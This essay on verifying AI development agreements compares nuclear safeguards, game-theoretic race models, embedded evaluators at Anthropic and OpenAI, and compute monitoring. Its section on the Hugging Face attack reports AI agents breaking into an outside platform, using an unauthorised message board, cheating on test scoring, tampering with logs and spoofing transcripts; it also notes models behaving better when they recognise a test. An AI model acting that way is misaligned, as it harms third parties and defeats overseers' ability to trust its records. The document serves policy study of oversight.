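The agency's ordinary work produced the decisive evidence only in North Korea. In the other five cases, the violation first came to light through a war, a confession, exiles or spies, though inspectors often established the details afterwards. We can't count violations that nobody has found, so we can't estimate d for undeclared sites from the table. It was probably low before 1991. The Additional Protocol should have raised it, but Iran no longer applies the protocol, and Syria never brought it into force.

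On the other hand, no state is known to have taken a significant quantity from a declared plant while inspectors were checking it regularly. Deterrence is a natural explanation, because a state that takes the 25 kg of uranium-235 it needs from a store that inspectors measure runs a serious risk of being caught. The cheats mostly built secret plants instead, which cost more, took longer and gave spies and defectors more to reveal. Safeguards on declared material therefore seem to make a bomb slower and harder to get, even when they don't change a government's mind.

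Iran is an imperfect test of what happens when monitoring weakens. It cut back inspectors' access in February 2021 and began to enrich uranium to 60% two months later, but both steps were part of a campaign to win relief from American sanctions, so the loss of monitoring may not have caused the enrichment. Iran also enriched to 60% openly, with the agency's knowledge. The NPT sets no limit on enrichment, so a state can come within weeks of having bomb material while inspectors accurately report every kilogram. At that point even a prompt report may leave other governments too little time to act.

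Deterrence also depends on what a state expects to lose. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that sanctions have rarely stopped a nuclear programme already under way, but since the late 1970s have discouraged states that depend on the United States from starting one. The states that go ahead are mostly those with little to lose from American sanctions, which makes both sanctions and safeguards look weaker than they are. If Miller is right, a credible threat from one powerful country can deter many states even when the Security Council is too divided to act. But it would do little to deter a state that is already under heavy sanctions or at war with that country, as Iran is now.

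## Would visible cheating be enough to restrain an AI race?

Even a prompt report of cheating may come too late in a race to build advanced AI, as it may when a state is only weeks from having bomb material. The fishing agreement works partly because the two countries will fish again next season, and because a country that cheats still needs the other's restraint when the report arrives. One season of overfishing also brings only a modest gain, and both countries know what counts as overfishing. These conditions are less certain to hold in an AI race.

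### What would count as cheating?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a future in which states limit the size of new training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. The limit could slow development slightly or stop it. A monitor can in principle measure how much computation a state uses. But states fear a rival's capability, and a state could pull ahead without breaking the limit by finding better methods, which can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computation.

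A ban on research that makes AI more capable would address the real concern more directly, but would be harder to apply. It would probably allow safety research, which uses the same chips, and a technique that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful. An honest laboratory could therefore appear to be cheating, and such false alarms would make the agreement harder to sustain.

The payoffs are also less favourable to cooperation than in fishing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which states care more about their capability relative to a rival's than about absolute safety. A state that pauses alone becomes less secure immediately, while the danger from unsafe AI lies in the future. In the earlier notation, the temptation α and the victim's loss β are both large. In the laboratory, a large β discouraged people from cooperating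 even when they could see every move.

### What if a cheat can win for good?

The earlier limit on a monitor's delay assumed that a cheat earns α per period until the report arrives and nothing afterwards. Suppose instead that the report takes T periods, and that by then the cheat has, with probability w, won a permanent lead worth W per period. Retaliation no longer affects a cheat with such a lead. Restraint is then the better choice only if

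α(1 − δ^T) + δ^T·w·W ≤ 1.

The first term is what the cheater gains before the report, and the second is its expected gain from the lead. The right side is the value of honest cooperation, which yields 1 per period. The table uses α = 2, δ = 0.9 and W = 3, so a permanent lead is worth three times as much as cooperation. The last column shows how likely the cheater is to have won if each period of secret work gives it a 5% chance of winning.

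| Delay T | Highest tolerable w | w at 5% per period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

This agreement could survive a detection delay of six periods if cheating could not produce a permanent lead, but only three if a cheat had a 5% chance of gaining one in each period. Holding w fixed as T grows would make a slow monitor look more effective than it is, because a cheat with more time is more likely to win.

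Patience helps much less here than in the fishing game. The agreement can hold only if w is no more than 1/W, however patient the parties are and however fast the monitor is. A patient cheat cares more about losing future cooperation, but also about gaining a lead that lasts forever. If the lead is worth ten times as much as cooperation, no agreement of this kind can hold when a cheat has more than a 10% chance of winning the lead before others respond.

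### What do models of the race assume about monitoring?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, models a race between two countries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country develops it either at a baseline pace or faster, with less attention to risk. The country that gets there first wins a larger prize. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the system.

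G is the amount a country adds to its expected prize by accelerating alone. If this raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, and first place is worth 8 more than second, G is 2. If the countries choose only once and G is larger than c, they face a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, each prefers the baseline pace as long as the other keeps to it, but will accelerate if it expects the other to do so. A monitor could then help by reassuring each country that the other has not started to race.

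In the repeated version, each round passes without AGI with probability p, and the game ends when AGI arrives. Each country sees what the other did and accelerates permanently after any violation. Abraham and colleagues also include the returns from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. They say cooperation needs verification but do not model it.

Adding a delay is simple if the returns along the way do not depend on the countries' pace. A country that accelerates in secret for T rounds has a probability of 1 − p^T of seeing AGI arrive before anyone responds. Cheating does not pay if (1 − p^T)G is at most c, which can be rewritten as

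p^T ≥ 1 − c/G.

This is the same condition as for a late report in the fishing game, with p in place of the discount factor and G/c in place of the temptation. With G at 2, c at 1 and p at 0.9, the agreement can again survive a delay of six rounds. If AGI comes closer and p falls to 0.8, the agreement can survive only three. A monitor that was fast enough when the agreement began may therefore be too slow later, even if it reports just as quickly.

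*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which starts ahead, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states consider a catastrophe bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If both worry about it too little, they race. In between, both may want to pause but fear being the only one to do so, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake it. The model does not include verification, but a monitor would probably be most useful where both states want to pause and neither trusts the other. It would help less with a laggard that prefers to race even when it knows the leader has paused.

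In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a different bargain between two states that build up knowledge through research. Any discovery might be the breakthrough that ends the race, and either state's research can cause accidents that harm both. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research and the leader shares some of its older discoveries. If either breaks the bargain, both return to racing.

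The size of the gap between leader and laggard matters because each state has to prefer the deal to a race. In one numerical example, the deal works only when the gap is two discoveries. A laggard only one discovery behind would rather try to overtake, and a leader three or more ahead would rather stop sharing because the laggard is no longer much of a threat.

In the main version of the model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager then let the laggard do research in secret, though an accident or extensive use of its discoveries would expose it. For some parameter values, such as when the breakthrough is far off or accidents are very harmful, the laggard does better by not cheating, even though nobody is checking. They also find that the deal can survive if the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, provided the leader has to hand one over on a fixed schedule.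 These results are encouraging for an early agreement, but less so when the breakthrough seems close, because secret research is then more likely to win the race.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses an evolutionary model, in which developers tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate their best strategy. Safe developers pay for precautions and progress more slowly, while unsafe ones may lose everything in a disaster. If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, unsafe conduct spreads even though the group would do better if everyone were safe.

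Han and colleagues then let pairs of developers promise to be safe. If one breaks the promise, the other developer or an outside institution slows the violator down. Safe conduct becomes much more common in the range where it was needed, and developers who made no promise remain free to take risks when the danger is low. But the model has no detection errors, so it cannot show how accurate a monitor needs to be. It also has the penalty take effect during the race, which a decisive lead would prevent.

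### How long can a verified pause last?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explicitly includes a monitor, which the two countries pay for. A leading country and a follower six months behind both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research, while their stock of computing power doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. After a year of honest restraint it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The follower would catch up faster because it would have more chips, even though the gap in capability would be the same.

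The monitor finds secret work at random times and never raises a false alarm. In the main example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1. A country caught in time gets only the race payoff of 1. A 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating, because the expected value of cheating is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, just under the 2.5 from pausing. If the monitor has 12 months to catch the cheating, it needs to find secret work at a rate of only 0.032 times per month, or about once every 31 months on average.

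As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, the monitor has to work faster, which costs more. By month 18.9, deterring a secret advance costs as much as either country gains from the pause, and after that they would no longer agree to pay. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that point to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after the monitor finds cheating, the point moves to month 10.9. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts.

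A monitor that deters cheating in this model may still leave governments very exposed, because a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Keeping that figure below 10% would require about 0.19 findings per month at the start of the pause, roughly three and a half times the most that either country would pay for. Governments that doubt that their rival will respond to incentives may well want this stronger protection.

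Similar countries also have less time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. At the main example's monitoring cost, no agreement between them is possible, but one becomes possible at half that cost.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

After a violation in the fishing game, each country does best by overfishing if its partner overfishes. Restarting an AI race may be much less attractive, because it could bring back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. In Gan's main example, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if one country races and 40% if both do. The leader still prefers to restart, because the chance to regain its share of control is worth 1.2 to it, while the extra cost and danger amount to only 0.8.

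The result changes under the higher risks from the paper's own simulation of AI development, in which an immediate race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than join such a race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After about six months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the leader's threat to race believable. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

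This problem cannot arise in the RAND model, because the model assumes that the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If a second racer adds little danger, a more dangerous technology gives both sides more reason to keep the agreement. But if a second racer adds a lot of danger, that also weakens the threat to race in response to cheating, which supports the agreement. Governments would then need another response, such as trade sanctions, that would hurt even a country that may be about to gain a large advantage.

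### Can seeing a rival's progress speed up the race?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed that teams may take more risks when they know more about one another. In one case of their model, two teams each consider losing as bad as a disaster. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, and each chooses a level of precaution, also between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the higher value of skill minus precaution wins. The winner's level of precaution is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

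If nobody knows how skilled either team is, both choose a precaution level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both skill levels are public and one team is 0.2 ahead, a leader that chose 0.5 could lose to a rival that chose slightly less than 0.3. The leader therefore cuts its level to 0.2, where the rival cannot win even with no precautions. The average lead between two such teams is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%.

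Stafford and Trager point out that this happens because the teams know exactly what they must do to win, and because the slightest advantage wins everything. Real developers do not know precisely what a breakthrough requires. The teams also choose only once, so information about conduct cannot help them enforce an agreement, as it can in a repeated game.

A monitor therefore needs to separate information on capability from information on compliance. A rival's test scores show how close it is to winning, while a report that it kept to the limit on training runs shows only that it kept its promise, and gives the other side less reason to hurry. This is another reason for a monitor to publish only its verdict on compliance.

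Monitors cannot always separate information about compliance from information about who is ahead. If an agreement forbids AI above a certain level of ability, a monitor has to measure ability to check compliance, and a report of a violation reveals that the cheater may be ahead. Governments also need a rough idea of the gap between them to know how quickly a monitor must report. A limit on computation would separate the two kinds of information better than a limit on ability, but it would miss some of the progress that governments worry about.

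Information on compliance may not stop a race if it arrives too slowly. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that would each like to stop a dangerous race if the other did. Stopping is permanent, and a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If this delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster, because a firm that stops cannot expect its rival to follow soon enough. In their main numerical example, every equilibrium ends the race when news arrives faster.

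The firms may also doubt each other. Suppose each believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that an irrational rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh measure time so that a continuing race causes disaster after one unit on average. If news of a rival's actions takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive, two rational firms can still agree to stop immediately. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, they race until disaster in every equilibrium, because each prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Below 0.56 units, news arrives fast enough for a firm to gain by stopping first. Making a monitor faster could therefore make matters worse before it makes them better, at least when trust is very low.

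### Does a decisive lead defeat every monitor?

People who doubt that monitoring could restrain an AI race can point to the limit of 1/W. If a few weeks of secret work gave a developer a good chance of permanent dominance, even a perfectly accurate report would come too late for anyone to act on it. AI that helps improve itself makes this more plausible, because a small lead could grow quickly.

The opposing view is that early warning keeps a cheater's lead small. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is most stable when defecting adds the least to a party's chance of winning. If verification is almost real-time, a defector would have to complete its decisive move extremely quickly, perhaps within hours, because the other side could otherwise resume its own work before falling far behind.

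Both views fit the same condition and differ mainly on how fast w rises with T. Gan's simulation somewhat supports the second view. If the follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and the leader doesn't respond until the end, the follower overtakes the leader, whose capability is frozen. But the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, at month 39.6, because the follower can no longer learn from a rival that is ahead and its own research is much slower. Cheating is decisive in this simulation only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to attack or coerce the leader. Between countries with similar research capacity, the leader would have less chance of recovering.

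Early warning seems sufficient against a breakout that takes many months, provided the other side is ready and willing to respond. It is much less convincing against one that takes days, because governments would need time to check the evidence and agree on what to do. An agreement also can't rely on one fixed deadline, like the IAEA's one month for material that is close to bomb-ready. In Gan's example, if the follower started cheating on the first day of the pause, a report ten months later would arrive before it caught up. If it started a year into the pause, a report with the same delay would come more than a month too late.

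## Could AI safety institutes and independent evaluators be the monitor among AI developers?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down and proposed a way to check that it did. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and the evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the proposal and rejects it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outside evaluators access, though on narrower terms than Amodei's wording suggests.

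### What do evaluators get to see?

Britain and the United States each have a public body that tests advanced AI. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American body, part of the Department of Commerce, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Both test models before release, but only if the developer agrees. They need no permission to test models that anyone can download. Neither can fine a company or stop a release. Both belong to a group of similar bodies that took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members work on testing methods and do not rule on whether a company has kept a promise.

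Private evaluators have gained deeper access to AI developers. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how they misbehave. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Until recently, such groups mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release, and the developer often published the results. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its work, includes findings on GPT-5.6 that OpenAI published in its document about the model in July 2026.

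Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release is too late, because the model can do serious harm long before then, while its developer is using it internally. The risk also depends on the company's own controls, which a tester without inside access cannot see. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo has an interest in this argument, because it is one of the groups that companies would invite in, but the argument seems right. An agreement to slow down AI development would mostly concern models that nobody outside the company has used.

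METR ran a first joint exercise in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies made no redactions that mattered to its conclusions other than those it discloses. So four competitors have accepted the same monitor at the same time, at least for a month.

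### Who decides what they may publish?

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The table gives the main terms for three of these arrangements.

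| Evaluator | Access | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with tools like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, and remarks by employees need its confirmation or independent proof |
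| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI may not ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). But OpenAI can ask evaluators to delay publication, and its ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a veto over part of Transluce's work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Rival companies will not see them, although a company that broke an agreement on pace would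 do so with internal-only models.

METR's work at OpenAI should come closer to what such an agreement needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It can sample versions of the model from different stages of the run and choose what to look for within the agreed access. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to let METR assess the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, in line with a proposal METR published on 14 October. As Mowshowitz notes, Goodfire's role is more like a contractor's, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

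An important protection for evaluators is that they can disclose how a company limited their work. METR can disclose whether a company redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. Apollo can explain publicly what limited its work, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the deal. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If a company removes an embarrassing finding, readers can therefore see that something is missing and draw their own conclusions. This works best when redactions are rare. If a company always removes most of the evidence for ordinary commercial reasons, readers learn little from one more redaction.

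OpenAI's terms disappointed many safety researchers. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

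### What did METR find at Anthropic?

METR's first long stay inside a company produced a conclusion with most of the evidence missing. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

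METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. Outsiders cannot check how METR got from the evidence to its estimate, as with any monitor that publishes only its conclusion.

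The private access did expose one weakness in what Anthropic had told the public. In August, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but it would have misled readers, and only someone who had seen both versions could point this out.

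METR also reviewed whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold that the company had defined as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In a harsher review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

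These reviews count against Gyges's charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that many of these staff would have to step aside under the standards of financial auditing. The reviews show that METR will contradict Anthropic in public on matters of evidence, but not how it would behave if a finding might cost the company billions or end METR's access. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can withdraw the access whenever it likes, still applies.

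Speed of improvement would also be hard to write into an agreement. METR's main estimate, based on benchmark scores, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If the companies had agreed to stay below 1.5 times their old pace, METR could have reported a probable violation by Anthropic, but under some of those analyses the company would have been well within the limit. A monitor with estimates this uncertain would raise many false alarms or miss many violations.

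The report also showed every rival how fast Anthropic was moving, and knowing a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous. Because there was no agreement on pace, the report could not reassure anyone that Anthropic was keeping to one.

### What did outsiders add after the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. This was the best-known case of AI misconduct that year, and OpenAI disclosed it itself the same month. According to The Decoder, the first explanation was that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions.

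Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR published their findings on 26 August and took no payment for the work. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it and tried to tamper with logs.

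The investigation therefore did not detect the misconduct, but it gave a fuller and somewhat different account of it. According to the statement reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to the conclusions apart from those marked in the text. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, which should worry anyone who designs a monitor for AI. An IAEA inspector can rely on a seal because nuclear material cannot falsify records, but some of the records an AI evaluator reads may come from the systems under investigation.

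In September, first Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators. A committee of the House of Representatives held a briefing on AI systems that escape control, and six companies signed an accord at the White House. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that a White House task force told AI companies in October to report incidents. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. It is hard to say how much of this the investigation caused, because the attack was alarming enough to prompt a response by itself and OpenAI had already made it public.

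METR had urged companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to submit the most serious ones to independent researchers. But the investigators were at OpenAI only because the company had let them in, and American law still gives evaluators no right to investigate the next attack.

### What have the companies promised the White House?

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the government released on 29 September. It contained four commitments but no dates. The White House published deadlines on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum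 internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, and Semafor called the accord "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. OpenAI has presented its four embedded evaluators as a way of meeting its commitment under the accord, so a six-week arrangement like Transluce's may count.

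The accord also doesn't specify who may be an auditor. Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, argues in Fortune that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Desai asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from rules that require qualified assessors, but the complaint is fair. The accord does not define a conflict of interest, and a firm that helped design a company's controls could apparently audit them too.

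The Gujarat experiment suggests what can go wrong when a factory picks and pays its own auditor. Some AI evaluators have dealt with the payment half of this problem. METR and Transluce accept no money from the companies they assess, only the use of computers and models, and Anthropic says an evaluator should own no shares in the company it evaluates. But the companies still choose who evaluates them. Transluce had to submit the names of its staff for OpenAI's approval, and it depends on OpenAI's goodwill for the fuller assessment the two have planned for early 2027. An evaluator in that position might soften a finding without being asked.

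Nobody rechecks the evaluators' work either. OpenAI's evaluators mostly cover separate subjects, so one group's report would not reveal another's mistake. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to pay for them and protect their independence. If a public fund paid evaluators and a public body assigned them, the arrangement would be much more like the one that worked in Gujarat.

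### How do they compare with the law merchant?

In the model, five conditions let medieval traders rely on a judge who could not enforce payment: a shared rule, a reason to consult the record, victims who complained, a verdict that others could read, and partners who could refuse to trade. Of these, AI evaluators have made the most progress on producing verdicts that others can read.

METR's reports are public, and Apollo has promised two of its own. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. But current verdicts are less simple than those of the judge, who told merchants whether a stranger had an unpaid judgment. In its November review, METR called it "plausible" that a company had crossed a threshold the company had set for itself. This may be an honest description of the evidence, but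 customers would find it hard to base a boycott on it, since one could read it as a violation and another as a near miss.

The verdicts are vague partly because there is no shared rule. Under the accord, each company sets its own minimum standards for safety controls, so an auditor at one company might approve something that an auditor at another would reject. The deadlines concern teams, auditors and meetings, so a company could meet every one and still develop AI as fast as it can. Before evaluators could monitor an agreement on pace, the companies would have to agree on a measurable limit.

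Victims who could report a violation are also scarce. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, and it is now in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. But if a company secretly trains a model faster than it promised, nobody outside notices a loss. The most likely source of evidence is an employee, and OpenAI's terms can discourage employees from coming forward. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. The company then learns who wanted to talk. Random inspections can't protect informants' identities if a rule reveals them to their employer. OpenAI probably has security reasons for the rule, since a casual conversation could reveal valuable secrets. Interviews with randomly chosen employees would help, as long as informants could raise concerns in them instead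 of having to contact the evaluator themselves.

A business that buys access to an AI model without reading any evaluator's report loses no rights. In the trading model, a trader who had not paid for a query could not appeal, so every trader made one. Others could create a similar incentive to check evaluators' reports. An insurer might refuse to cover damage caused by an AI model unless the customer had checked for a recent independent assessment, or a government department might require one before it signed a contract.

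### Who could withhold something, and has anyone?

A report deters only if it costs the company something. Suppose a company earns 1 per period while it keeps a promise and α in the period when it breaks it. An evaluator reports the breach with probability d, and the report costs the company a share s of everything it would have earned later. Breaking the promise does not pay if

d × s × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ α − 1.

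With α at 2 and δ at 0.9, d × s must be at least 0.11. An evaluator that catches half of all breaches would deter them if a bad report cost the company 22% of its future business. With α at 7, d × s must be at least 0.67, so even an evaluator that catches everything would need a response that destroyed two thirds of that business. (This leaves out false alarms and the chance of winning a permanent lead, which both make deterrence harder.)

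Customers have the money to impose such a loss, but they may not want to. A merchant avoided a known cheat because he would have been the next victim. A company that breaks an agreement to slow down may have the best model on the market, so its customers gain from the breach, at least in the short run. A report that a model is unsafe to use gives them more reason to leave than a report that its developer moved too fast.

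Insurers are better placed to act on a bad report, because they would pay for some of the damage. They could raise premiums or refuse cover, though they would have to understand how much the reported problem could cost them.

Rival companies could respond by abandoning their own restraint, as the second fishing country does, though for now they have little to abandon. Altman made his September promise after Anthropic had announced its own plan, which shows that rivals do respond to each other. But the terms of a promise are harder to match. OpenAI's later arrangement was narrower, and, as Mowshowitz points out, the company didn't mention Altman's original pledge when it announced the arrangement.

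No customer, insurer or rival seems to have withheld anything from Anthropic or OpenAI because of an evaluator's report, although contracts and insurance terms are often secret. NPR reported that METR's November findings led some people to call for new regulation. The clearest case of a government trying to penalize a company for misconduct is California's lawsuit, in which the state is acting as an enforcer through the courts.

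Governments therefore look like the most promising partners. They buy AI systems and could refuse to buy from a company with a bad report, and they can also pass laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Another, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

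The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The evaluators could then check companies against a common rule, and a bad report would reach someone with the power to act on it. Companies could no longer end the arrangement when they disliked a finding.

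Companies would also be less open with evaluators who could stop a release. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report knowing that METR could embarrass it but not stop a release. If a regulator with that power were reading, a company would have more reason to word its private reports carefully and leave out its doubts. A legal duty to disclose would help, but evaluators would still have to know what to ask for.

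The draft would also take effect slowly, since most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at the rate METR estimated, it will make about as much progress in those 18 months as it would have made in three years at its earlier pace.

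## Could compute verifiers support an agreement between states?

A law that slowed American AI companies would leave Chinese ones free to carry on. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes an interview in which Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might keep going. An evaluator invited by a company can't settle that doubt, since a rival government has little reason to trust it. Researchers who design deals between states have therefore concentrated on the computing power, or "compute", that AI runs on, because outsiders can measure it.

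### Why monitor computing power?

Developers need data, algorithms and chips to make an AI model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but somebody has to make, ship, power and cool every chip. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that chips are the easiest of the three to control because they are physical. The largest training runs keep thousands of chips busy for weeks or months in buildings that satellites can see, so evidence of a run can appear before the model is ready.

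Compute is only a proxy for capability, and better methods weaken the link between them. If these methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then after two years a training run at the legal limit can achieve what once took four times as much compute. Daley points out that a finished model can also gain abilities without another training run by computing for longer before it answers, which an agreement that covers only training would not address.

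Verifiers could also miss small sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They also note that the best gaming graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. One of six papers listed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) examines how far distributed training threatens controls on compute and suggests countermeasures. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are fairly hopeful that cloud companies could spot customers who split up their work to stay below a limit. That would help a government police its own companies, but it would help much less if the government itself were cheating and the cloud company were on its side.

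### What does each method see?

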